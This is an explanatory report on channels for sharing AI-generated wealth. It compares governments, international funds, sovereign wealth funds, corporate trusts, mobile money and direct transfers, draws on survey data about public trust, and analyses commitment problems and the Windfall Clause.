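# Which institutions could credibly deliver AI gains when trust in governments is low

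## The channels proposed and how to judge them

AI gains are the profits, share values and added output that come from advanced artificial intelligence. A large part of them has so far gone to a few companies and their owners. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026 and closed the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, was worth about $1.95 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the end of September, and Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, valued staff options and other equity at close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the offer price. Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google are all AI developers, meaning companies that build the most capable AI systems.

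There are reasons to expect the concentration to last. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out that wages spread fairly widely because everyone has one brain, whereas people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. Ownership of AI is narrower still, because few firms can afford to train a leading model, and a finished model can run almost at once on whatever computers its owner can get. In the United States, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The paper argues that if AI one day does all essential work, income will flow increasingly to the owners of computers and robots, and only policies that share that ownership, or the income from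 it, will narrow the gap for long.

Clare, Manning and Dennis note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that markets may spread AI's benefits without an institution, since people in over 150 countries have downloaded open models and the price of using advanced models is falling fast. Cheap access helps users but gives them no stake in the companies, so it does not answer the argument from ownership.

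Most plans for sharing AI gains include little about how to deliver them. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, a government payment is added in full to household income, with no term for money that goes missing or people who go unpaid. An essay in Noema objects that the best-known ideas rest entirely on the assumption that redistribution will work. All the plans for sharing, including the 2026 American plans for public stakes in AI companies (*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several), depend on somebody people will trust to collect the money, hold it for decades and pay it out.

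The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, surveyed 33 of its member countries and found that 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43% had little or none. A majority trusted it in only eight of those countries, according to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026). The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service reports in *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* that 27% of Americans trusted the federal government when asked the same question. The Collective Intelligence Project, in *Built on Shared Knowledge*, concluded from a survey on AI wealth that "we cannot assume trusted institutions into existence".

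### The four parts of a channel

A channel is the whole route by which money goes from AI developers to people, and it has four parts. The source may be a tax, a gift of shares or a portion of profits. The custodian holds the money or shares until payout. The rule-setter decides who gets how much and can change that decision. The payment system, such as a bank account, a phone wallet or a cash point, gets the money to each person.

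A finance ministry could fill all four roles, but they can also be split among institutions. For example, an AI developer in California could give newly issued shares to a foundation in Geneva, which would hold them. A council of delegates from many countries could write the rules for paying out the dividends, and a phone company in Kenya could credit the money to its customers' mobile wallets. A person might trust some of these four institutions and not others. Some are also easier to replace than others. The foundation can hire another phone company if the first performs badly, but if the developer gains influence over the council, the other three institutions will keep working smoothly in the developer's interest.

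Two existing schemes show how much a recipient's claim depends on the rules, even when the source and custodian of the money look similar. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend, typically between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from a fund that grew out of casino revenue. Yelizarova compares the legal strength of the two in *The Missing Institution*. Alaska's dividend rests on an ordinary statute, and the state can reduce or pause it in a budget crisis. The Cherokee claim is much firmer because the dividend is a legal entitlement under tribal law. The tribe keeps children's shares in trust until they grow up.

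Judging each part of a channel separately also makes low trust in government easier to interpret. The OECD found that people trust the civil service, the courts and local government significantly more than the national government. About two-thirds of recent users are satisfied with administrative services, but people have much less confidence that governments will balance competing interests fairly or take hard long-term decisions. This suggests that many people who would not want their government to set the rules for twenty years could still accept its offices making the payments. The survey did not ask about AI gains, so this is an inference.

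### Six candidates

Six kinds of institution or method recur in the proposals. They compete only partly, because they do different jobs within a channel.

Unlike the other candidates, states can compel AI developers to pay. A government can use the tax revenue to send everyone cash, usually called universal basic income, or to provide free housing, food and care as universal basic services. It can also do every job in the channel itself, which reduces the need for coordination but leaves recipients with nobody else to turn to if the government changes its policy.

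Most countries have no leading AI developer to tax, and much of the income from AI in those countries goes to owners abroad. International funds are meant to address this problem. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes a global fund for AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for, and a "Windfall Trust", which would redirect a percentage of the returns from advanced AI to all living people. Clare and colleagues add an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. They also warn that companies may resist sharing profits and that states may be reluctant to divert resources. Funding is the weak point of an international fund because it has no tax office or police to collect the money.

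Mobile money is an account with a phone company or wallet provider that a person uses by phone. Local agents exchange the balance for cash. It supplies only the payment system, so somebody still has to find the money and decide who should get it. It is attractive because it can reach people who live far from any bank without passing cash through local officials.

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that acts mainly as a custodian. Specific laws define how it receives its cash and when the state may take money out, according to an essay in Fortune (2026). Alaska's fund uses its returns to pay citizens, while Norway's helps to pay for public services, as Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. Norway's fund is worth roughly $2 trillion and has a reputation as the best-governed in the world, yet an essay from the Hoover Institution describes continuing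 political fights over which companies it may own and how it should vote its shares. Universal basic capital is a related scheme that gives each person shares or other assets of their own. Trammell and Ho rank the schemes by how much control they give citizens over the capital. Basic income gives the least, a sovereign wealth fund gives more because the state can vote as a shareholder, and basic capital generally gives the most. They concede that an assertive public fund under democratic control might in some respects be better than millions of small shareholders.

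Corporate trusts are trusts or foundations that hold shares or votes in a company for a stated purpose. Their funding is voluntary. Anthropic is putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, and its seven co-founders say they plan to donate 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The fund, staff pledges and company matches together could provide $156 billion for philanthropy. That would be a one-time payment of about $19 each if shared equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, but trustees choose which causes to fund, and no individual has a claim to the money.

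Finally, governments and charities make direct transfers, which are payments to individuals with no conditions on how they spend the money. Recipients can buy food or shares, and the method removes the officials and contractors who would otherwise turn the money into goods or services. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might still prefer to hand out assets: people may save too little or invest badly, wide ownership of capital may protect everyone from the power of the very rich, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than a small saver.

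### Four tests

The tests apply to a whole channel, whoever runs its parts.

Leakage is the share of the money sent that never reaches the people it was meant for, whether because of theft, fees, bribes at the cash point or payments to invented recipients. Reach is the share of the intended people who get paid. A channel can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a programme that pays only people with bank accounts and passports may have very little leakage but miss half the country.

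Durability is how likely a channel is to keep paying through changes of government, crises and disputes. Capture is control of a channel's money or rules by a group the channel is supposed to be independent of, whether officials, local elites or AI developers. Capture often leads to leakage or a shrinking list of recipients. It can also happen without affecting the accounts, as when a fund pays every dividend on time but votes its shares as the AI developer wishes.

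The first three tests combine into one number, the amount an entitled person can expect to receive. Take two channels, each of which should pay everyone $100 a year for 20 years. The figures are invented for illustration. The tight channel loses 5% of what it sends, reaches 95% of people and has a 5% chance each year of ending for good. The leaky channel loses 20%, reaches 80% and has a 1% chance of ending. The first year's payment is certain in both. Then

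expected delivery = $100 × (1 − leakage) × reach × (1 + s + s² + … + s¹⁹)

where s is the chance of surviving a given year, 0.95 for the tight channel and 0.99 for the leaky one. The multiplication assumes that money for people the channel misses stays with the custodian. If someone pockets it, it is already leakage, and the formula would count the loss twice.

| | Tight channel | Leaky channel |
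|---|---|---|
| Expected delivery in year 1 | $90.25 | $64.00 |
| Chance of still paying in year 20 | 38% | 83% |
| Expected total over 10 years | $724 | $612 |
| Expected total over 20 years | $1,158 | $1,165 |
| Expected total over 40 years | $1,573 | $2,119 |

Over 20 years the leaky channel comes out slightly ahead, so durability can make up for heavy losses. But the tight channel has the higher running total until the final year, so it is the better choice for anyone who cares mainly about the next decade.

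The result depends on things the formula leaves out. If people discount later money by 3% a year, the tight channel comes out ahead, $931 to $902. If the yearly payment grows, as a share of AI gains might, the comparison shifts toward the leaky channel. The result is also an average, so it doesn't show who loses out. If the leaky channel misses the same people every year, a fifth of those entitled get nothing in 20 years, and they are likely to be people without papers, phones or fixed addresses. The formula also assumes that the risk of a scheme ending is the same every year, but real schemes tend to end at particular moments, such as a change of government or a budget crisis.

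The number also doesn't measure what happens to the money after it arrives. When Russia privatised state companies after the Soviet collapse, it gave citizens vouchers for shares, but most people, short of cash and new to markets, sold them cheaply to brokers, and ownership ended up with a few. Yelizarova traces the rise of the oligarchs to this. A similar Czech scheme went better, which she credits to public education campaigns and a steadier economy, though comparing only two countries can't show how much each of those causes mattered.

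### Trust, trustworthiness and the evidence for each

The OECD's survey defines trust as the belief that a person or institution will behave as well as one expects. Trust is therefore an attitude of the person who relies on an institution, while trustworthiness is a quality of the institution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives competence and willingness to do what others trust one to do as the clear conditions of trustworthiness. It adds that trust is generally a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. The task matters here because a phone company may deserve trust to move money but not to decide who is poor.

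People can misplace both their trust and their distrust. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the examples of professionals who invested billions with the fraudster Bernard Madoff and parents who mistakenly refused the measles vaccine for their children. She concludes that polls give no useful evidence about trustworthiness, which is much harder to study because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. Audits and other checks can supply indirect evidence, but she notes that two or three decades of stricter accountability coincided with falling trust. Her partial explanation is that many reports are of no use to the non-experts who have to decide whom to trust.

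Public belief in a channel still matters. People who expect a fund to cheat them may never register, which lowers reach, and few voters will defend a scheme they think is crooked, which lowers durability. To deliver AI gains credibly, a channel has to perform well and let ordinary people see that it does.

Different kinds of evidence help in judging different aspects of a channel. Surveys show whom people believe they could rely on, and for what. Theory can identify who would profit from breaking a promise before anyone has broken it, but not how often promises are broken. Randomised trials, in which researchers assign people or places by lot to receive payments or not, show delivery and are the best guide to what the money does once it arrives. Audits and operating records add estimates of leakage, but they cover only what somebody recorded or an auditor thought to look for.

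Judging whether a channel will last takes a long record. If one hypothetical channel has a 5% chance of ending each year and another has a 1% chance, the first has an 86% chance of surviving a three-year trial and the second has a 97% chance, so three good years hardly distinguish them. Over 20 years, the chances are 36% and 82%. Even then, the available records make funds look more durable than they are, because funds that lasted still publish reports and most funds that governments emptied after a few years do not.

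## Whom people say they trust to share AI wealth

In February 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project, working with the Windfall Trust, asked people how they would want wealth from AI to be shared and who should distribute it. The project runs Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys on AI, and the trust works on plans for a global AI dividend. The project reports 1,041 participants from 64 countries. They answered multiple-choice questions, wrote down their reasons and voted on one another's reasons.

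Most respondents (56%) distrusted their own government to do what is right, and only 27% trusted it to any degree, while 70% trusted public research institutions and 52% trusted small businesses. AI companies ranked above governments and large technology companies, but nearer the bottom than the top. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on earlier rounds, put trust in AI companies at about 34% and trust in AI chatbots at 55%, so many people who trust the chatbots don't trust the companies that make them. When the project asked about the dangers of an AI wealth fund, participants most often chose corruption in distributing the money (48.7%), followed by government interference (32.2%).

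Just over half of participants (52%) wanted a small team of experts to set a global fund's rules when it is starting, but 69% preferred a large representative council once the fund has reached global scale. Nearly half (48%) wanted the council's members chosen mainly for their expertise, while 34% preferred elections and 11% preferred government appointment. A majority (55%) would give more money to fewer people in real need when the budget is tight, and 64% would help the poorest regions first, even if AI had not caused their poverty.

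These wishes are hard to combine. Somebody has to choose the experts, and many people who understand AI well work for AI developers, so developers might capture an expert council more easily than an elected one. Paying the neediest requires records of who is poor, and governments hold most of those. A fund that avoided governments entirely would have to build its own records or pay everyone the same amount.

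### Services for the community, cash from the fund

The most puzzling answers are about what form the money should take. If AI automates many jobs, 57% would want free public services for their community, such as healthcare, education, transport and housing. Only 10% chose direct cash, the least popular option. But when the project asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent directly to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services.

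The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to deliver them. Participants' distrust of governments and fear of corruption both fit this explanation, and direct cash payments bypass the officials they distrust.

Since 57% and 67% add up to 124%, at least 24% of participants must have chosen both services for their community and cash from the fund, so the apparent contradiction exists in individual people's answers. Distrust cannot be the whole explanation, because 27% trusted their government but only 9% chose the government route. At least two-thirds of those who trusted their government therefore preferred some other way of delivering the money.

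One possible reason is that the two questions are about different jobs. A government with hospitals can offer free treatment, while a new global fund would have to set up hospitals, schools and buses from scratch in dozens of countries. Even someone who trusted their own government completely could sensibly want it to provide services and a distant fund to send money.

The answers also depend on the options offered. In the project's paraphrase, the community question set four free services against an unspecified amount of cash. Free housing and healthcare are worth more than most proposed dividends, so a person might choose them without considering who runs them. The option that drew 9% in the fund question combined two quite different things, government grants and better services, and the word "government" alone puts many people off.

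A simple test would compare the answers of people who trust their government with those of people who don't, but the project's post does not include that comparison. If distrust causes the switch from services to cash, the switch should be much more common among people who distrust their government. A stronger test would ask half the participants about free clinics run by their government and the other half about the same clinics run by an independent fund. Much higher support for the independent clinics would back the project's interpretation.

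The Windfall Trust also has a stake in the subject. Yelizarova, one of its founding researchers, argues for a global dividend system, which is close to a global fund that pays cash to individuals. This is a reason to want the result repeated by someone with no proposal to promote, though it is not evidence that the partners slanted the questions.

### The people who answered

Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies, recruited the participants. About two-thirds (67%) were under 35, and most were urban and comfortable online. The project calls this a structured dialogue, "not a nationally representative opinion poll". It included 1,041 people in 64 countries, an average of about 16 per country, which is far too few to show how countries differ.

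Sources differ on the number of respondents in this round. The Collective Intelligence Project lists 904 on its page of representativeness scores, while Simpson, who compares four governments' AI strategies with what the public wants, gives 1,023 people in 62 countries. Different rules for dropping incomplete answers might explain the gap. The main result would hold even if all 137 people missing from the smallest count had chosen cash, since leaving them out would lower support for cash from 67% to 62%.

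Representativeness is a more serious problem. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, describes the measure that the project uses. It compares each group's share of the sample (p) with its share of the world's population (q):

score = 1 − ½ × (sum over all groups of |p − q|)

A score of 0.7 means that 30% of the sample would have to be in different groups for the sample to match the population. The survey scored 0.998 on gender and 0.70 on age. On groups that combine country, gender and age, it scored 0.296, the lowest of the eight rounds so far. The best possible score with 1,000 people is about 0.79.

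Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups, but this makes the results less precise. On average, a round of about 1,000 people has been only as precise as a random sample of 189 after the project weights it by country, gender and age, and as a random sample of about 100 after it weights by country and by town or countryside. With 189 people, the margin of error for a result near 50% is about 7 points either way. The preference for cash over government delivery is much larger than that, but the 52% who wanted a small expert team may not reflect a majority of the wider population.

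Hadfield points out that weighting cannot help where a group has no members in the sample, and that estimates will still be wrong if the people who answer are unlike others in their group. A sixty-year-old villager who takes paid surveys online, for example, is probably unlike her neighbours. More importantly, everyone Prolific pays can already receive money from a foreign company over the internet, so the survey gives the views on direct cash of people for whom it would work well. It leaves out people without internet access, whom a digital channel is most likely to miss. Simpson takes the survey as showing the priorities of the general population, but such a sample cannot support that conclusion.

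Some surveys done for other purposes have better samples. Afrobarometer, a network of African pollsters, interviewed 53,444 people in 39 countries between 2021 and 2023. By the project's own calculation, its mix of urban and rural respondents scored 0.94 for how well it matched the population of those countries, while the AI wealth survey scored 0.64 for how well it matched the world's. Adding a question about an AI fund to a survey like Afrobarometer's would provide much more evidence of what rural Africans want.

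### Distrust of governments and of AI companies

In the OECD's national samples, 43% of people distrust the government, compared with 56% in the Global Dialogues online sample. The surveys differ in wording, mix of countries and recruitment, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these. In the eight countries where the OECD found that most people trust the government, a finance ministry may well be the most credible institution to set the rules.

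Americans are among the more distrustful. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026), from the polling company Gallup, reports record lows in trust in the government to handle domestic and international problems, and in each of its three branches. *Record-High 89% in U.S. Say Government Corruption Widespread* (Vigers, 2026), also from Gallup, finds that the parties broadly agree about corruption.

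But trust in particular parts of the government depends a good deal on which party is in power. AP-NORC (2026), a public-opinion research centre, asked Americans how much they trusted information from federal agencies, before the 2024 presidential election and again in 2026, under a Republican president.

| At least moderate trust in federal agencies' information | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 26% | 49% |
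| Democrats | 72% | 41% |

Trusting an agency's information is different from trusting it to make payments, but a swing this large should worry anyone designing a fund that has to last for decades. If a federal agency ran an American AI fund, nearly everyone would suspect corruption, and support for the fund might switch parties whenever the White House did. That would put the fund at risk even if it paid every dividend correctly.

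People who distrust the government may still want it to act. In a Milken Institute and Harris poll cited by Fortune (2026), 80% of Americans wanted the government to start preparing programmes to help workers adjust to AI. Blue Rose Research (2026) polled 6,594 people in March and found that 79% worried the government lacks a plan for workers displaced by AI. More staff and better preparation might ease this doubt about competence, whereas a belief that officials steal calls for audits and rules that keep officials from handling the money.

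Americans also trust AI companies less than their government, at least on safety. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 adults during a public dispute between Anthropic and the government over a new model. Asked whom they trusted more to judge whether the model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they did not know enough to answer. In such disputes generally, 49% would give the government the final word and 15% would give it to the companies. Only 9% thought the regulations AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they mainly serve the companies.

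The Global Dialogues participants trusted AI companies more than governments, which seems to conflict with the Americans' answers. But the participants gave a general opinion, whereas the Americans had to pick a referee for one kind of decision. The participants were also unusually heavy users of AI, with 98% coming across AI systems at least weekly. Neither group was asked whether a developer should have any say over a fund that holds its shares, which is the question that matters most for AI gains.

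Verasight also asked whether several kinds of company do more good or more harm. For AI companies, 27% said more good and 37% said more harm. For banks and other financial institutions, 38% said more good and 20% said more harm. On reputation alone, an American fund would do better to pay through banks than through the AI developers' own apps.

### American support for an AI fund

The same Verasight survey measured support for Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund "owned by the American public". The pollsters randomly split the sample between two wordings. Support was 69% when the question attributed the plan to "a Senator" and 64% when it named Sanders. Each half had only about 850 people, so chance could produce a 5-point gap. Naming Sanders also raised strong support from 21% to 24% and strong opposition from 12% to 15%, as one might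 expect with a well-known politician.

The effect on Republicans looks larger. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 59% of them supported the plan when it was attributed to an unnamed senator, and 48% did when it was attributed to Sanders. The subgroups are small, but the drop suggests that even a popular fund could lose support in one party once people associate it with the other.

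These figures are weak evidence of trust in a custodian. The question did not mention who would run the fund, how it would vote its shares or whether anyone would receive a payment. The bill would put the fund under an independent, bipartisan commission (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*), but respondents did not see that detail. They also had no "not sure" option, which pushes people without an opinion to pick a side. When Verasight offered that option on the safety question, more than half chose it. The 69% is best read as support for taking shares from AI companies.

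Other polls asked what should happen to the wealth. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found that 65% thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit, including 75% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents. A cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits was the first choice of every group except the youngest, which leaned towards public ownership stakes, share transfers and retraining. Age alone is therefore unlikely to explain the preference for cash in the Global Dialogues sample, which is young, unless young people elsewhere think differently from young Americans.

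Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), a separate poll of 1,000 adults, also found that the most popular of seven ideas was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend. But people could choose as many ideas as they liked, and only 39.9% chose this one, barely ahead of free retraining at 37.3%.

Cash therefore leads in the American polls and comes last in the community question of the Global Dialogues. The options offered explain much of the difference. Americans chose between cash and policies such as retraining, public funds and easier unemployment benefits, and neither American poll offered free housing, transport and healthcare. People seem to like cash more than most ways of running a fund, but less than having their largest bills covered.

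Support can also weaken when people hear arguments for and against a policy. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports a test of 79 economic policies, including a national sovereign wealth fund. Respondents read short arguments for and against each policy before answering, and 61 policies still had more supporters than opponents. Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than those on taxation, income support, or ownership and governance. CSAIP adds that, of these ideas, the public is least familiar with new taxes and ownership schemes, so opinion on them may still change a good deal.

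All these American polls concern money for Americans. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) has the most relevant evidence on whether voters in rich countries would share with the rest of the world. The researchers surveyed 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom about a plan to limit carbon emissions worldwide and use the revenue to pay everyone on Earth a basic income. Three-quarters of the Europeans and half of the Americans supported it, even though they understood that it would cost them money. In experiments testing whether this support was sincere, political programmes did better when they included the plan. Yet the researchers observe that such policies are rarely part of public debate, so sincere majority support has not been enough to put one in place.

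### Reputation and delivery

CSAIP warns that a popular policy may not be an effective one, and a trusted institution may not be effective either. The 70% of people who say they trust public research institutions are probably thinking of vaccines or weather forecasts. Few research institutions have paid money to millions of people, checked identities at a cash point or refused a minister who wanted to borrow from the reserve. They might lose public trust if they took on this work, and a less trusted office might pay people on time. People may also change their opinion of an institution once it sends them money.

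No one in the Global Dialogues sample had any experience with a global AI fund. Founders of such a fund can use the answers to estimate how much goodwill to expect at the start and which fears to address first, but not to predict how much money would go missing or whether managers would keep to the rules once the fund was rich. Those outcomes depend on what the managers stand to gain by breaking the rules.

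## Why promises to share can fail, in theory

An AI developer that promises today to share a future fortune gives up very little, because the fortune may never arrive. If it does, keeping the promise will mean handing over a lot of money, and the developer will have far more lawyers and political influence than when it signed. Economists call this a commitment problem. Even if a promise is sincere, other people have little reason to rely on it when they can see that keeping it will not be in the promiser's interest.

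Governments have the same problem. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a mathematical theory of how capitalism survives crises, builds on work by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson. In the model, an elite shares just enough income to prevent a revolt. The danger of revolt comes and goes, so nobody can count on promises made at its height. Sharing lasts only if the majority gains some permanent power over the decision, such as the vote or social rights written into a constitution. A government that announced an AI dividend during a wave of layoffs would be in much the same position as the elite, and the dividend's legal form would matter more than its initial size.

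Some laboratory evidence supports the theory. *The Political Coase Theorem* tests the idea that people who can bargain without cost will agree on efficient policies, whoever holds power. Players who had more ways to bind themselves reached better outcomes, even when using them meant giving up some power. But small increases in their ability to bind themselves had little effect, so tightening a loose contract slightly may not help much.

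### When it pays to stop paying

Suppose a developer has agreed to pay T dollars a year for ever. If it stops, it keeps every later payment. A dollar due next year is worth less than a dollar today, so the developer discounts future payments at a yearly rate r, which makes the whole stream worth T/r. At 10%, for instance, $20 billion in the bank would earn $2 billion a year for ever, so a promise to pay $2 billion a year costs $20 billion. Stopping has a cost too. With probability q somebody makes the developer suffer for it, and the damages, new taxes, lost customers and departing staff add up to a penalty P. A developer that cares only about money keeps paying as long as

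T/r < qP

If the discount rate r is 10%, the chance of punishment q is 0.5 and the penalty P is $60 billion, the expected penalty is $30 billion. A developer that owes $2 billion a year would save $20 billion in present value by stopping, so it keeps its promise. If AI makes it so rich that it owes $10 billion a year, it would save $100 billion by stopping, so it breaks the promise, even if the contract and the people are the same. The promise fails once the developer owes more than $3 billion a year. Above $6 billion a year, even certain punishment would not be enough, because the developer would save more than the $60 billion penalty.

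Payments that keep pace with AI gains are harder to protect than flat payments, because there is more to gain by breaking the promise. If the $2 billion rises by 5% a year, the stream is worth T/(r − g), where g is the growth rate, or $40 billion, and the promise fails from the start. But a flat payment soon becomes small relative to the gains. A basic income that starts at 10% of all income from capital and stays fixed while that income grows by 7% a year is down to 2.6% after 20 years. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their own revenue.

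Under this formula, ordinary lawsuits are also a weak deterrent. If a court can only make the developer pay what it owes, P equals T/r, and the expected penalty is smaller than the saving whenever the developer has any chance of winning. With q at 0.5, the penalty would have to be more than double the debt to deter the developer.

Real companies are less single-minded than this. Some founders and staff would want to keep the promise, and a public default would embarrass them. But instead of defaulting outright, a developer can ask to renegotiate, or pay late and in part, and either would probably bring a smaller penalty than stopping. It may also use its new wealth to lower q and P by lobbying the people who would punish it.

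### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI developers voluntarily sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. The other party, a "distributor" such as a grant-making fund or a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, could sue if the developer did not pay. They cited OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns as one precedent, but the company has since abandoned that cap.

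Company directors in the United States have a duty to act in the company's interest, and giving away hundreds of billions of dollars looks like a breach of it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the clause by its expected cost when it is signed, as they do with share options. For example, the options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year it was valued at $100 million, were worth more than $5.3 billion when he used them in 2012 and 2013. Shareholders would also have only about three years from signing to challenge the clause.

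A company's payment depends on its yearly pre-tax profits as a share of world output, so the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. In the illustrative schedule, it pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. O'Keefe and colleagues use 1% of world output as the rough threshold for a windfall. The small payments below that level are intended to build a habit of paying and make it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

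A company with profits of 2% of world output would therefore owe

(0 × 0.1%) + (1% × 0.9%) + (20% × 1%) = 0.209% of world output,

which is about 10% of its profits. The dollar figures below assume world output of roughly $120 trillion a year.

| Profits as a share of world output | Yearly profits | Amount owed | Share of profits owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $600 billion | $4.8 billion | 0.8% |
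| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10.5% |
| 5% | $6 trillion | $971 billion | 16.2% |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion | 18.1% |

The $251 billion in the third row would come to about $31 a year for each person in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company whose profits had ever reached 1% of world output. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06%, and only Saudi Aramco's were above 0.1%. To reach 1% today, a developer would need a yearly profit of about two-thirds of Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading. The schedule counts profits rather than share prices, so a developer that makes a loss owes nothing, however rich its shareholders have become. The schedule would therefore not cover most of the gains that investors and staff have made from AI so far.

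The trigger is deliberately high, to make the promise cheap to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues work through the example of a company that in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise costs the company about $649 million at signing, similar to the largest corporate donations of the time. But in 2060, once the windfall has arrived, the remaining payments would cost it $4.9 trillion at the same discount rate, about 7,500 times as much. If the company had an even chance of getting away with default, only a penalty of nearly $10 trillion would keep it paying.

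### Ways out of the contract

Yelizarova objects that companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits and put off reaching the threshold indefinitely. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the contract could bind the parent company and count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earns them. A company that paid dividends before paying what it owed under the clause would be breaking the law. Reinvestment is harder, because a developer that spends all its income on new data centres may report little profit for years. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want to punish prudent investment, so they leave the accounting rules for later.

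A developer could also sell its most promising AI to a company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer overpaid. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English contract law, describes a way round this. The developer sells a business unit early, while few outsiders expect the unit to earn a windfall, and takes payment in the buyer's shares, which it passes straight to its own shareholders. If the buyer acted in good faith, an English court will not undo the sale. It can only award damages, which may be very small if it dismisses the lost windfall as "remote speculation".

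According to the analysis, a developer about to receive a windfall will usually do better by breaking the contract, because it then faces only a chance of having to pay the same sum plus legal fees, rather than certain payment. Writing a much larger penalty into the contract may not help, because English courts strike out penalties that are out of all proportion to the interest they protect. The argument may not apply in other legal systems, and it is weaker once the profits have appeared, because a court could then add up what the company owes.

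The AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised a broader worry about enforcement. *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* (Leike, 2020) imagines a company with $11 trillion in yearly profits, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion a year on escaping the clause. That is a million times the perhaps $10 million available to write the contract today. Leike compared this with the British libel case in which McDonald's spent several million dollars against two campaigners who had about £30,000. The campaigners lost, even though they were outspent by less than a thousand to one.

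Leike says he made up his figures. Under the illustrative schedule the company would owe closer to $2 trillion, but that is still 200,000 times the drafting budget. A reader replied that legal spending brings diminishing returns, and that eventually a case depends on the judge and the evidence. That is probably right about the courtroom, but money can buy other things. O'Keefe and colleagues list bribing or threatening lawmakers, judges and witnesses among the ways the clause could fail. Their suggested defences include making the developer pay the distributor's lawyers and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the developer in court.

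Yelizarova and the law student both think shares in the developer would be safer than a promised share of its profits. Shares give the holder a legal claim on future value, and an English court is more likely to order a company to hand over a unique class of shares than to enforce a promise of money. If the developer issues the shares at signing, the distributor already has its claim when the large gains arrive.

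### Reasons to sign, and to stay in

O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to sign a windfall clause for the goodwill of customers, staff and governments. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found another possible motive, the fear of a reckless race. They extend an earlier model in which several companies compete to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Each company has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, and the one with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. Companies sacrifice more safety when the race is closer.

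A windfall clause makes the race less intense because a company that must give away much of the prize gains less by winning, and its rivals lose less if it wins. With two companies and middling values for the other quantities, the model's formulas give a 23% chance of disaster without a clause and none if both companies pledge the whole prize. Both companies benefit from this pledge if a dollar given away is worth at least 58% as much to them as a dollar they keep. With five companies the race is more dangerous, and 33% is enough. This explains the finding that firms often gain by joining, and gain most when competition is fiercest.

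Few companies would value a dollar given to strangers at anything near 58 cents. They might come closer if they could influence how the money is spent, and O'Keefe and colleagues mention offering that influence as one way to persuade them. But getting developers to sign then conflicts with avoiding capture, because the terms that make a developer willing to pay into a fund may also give it a say over the fund.

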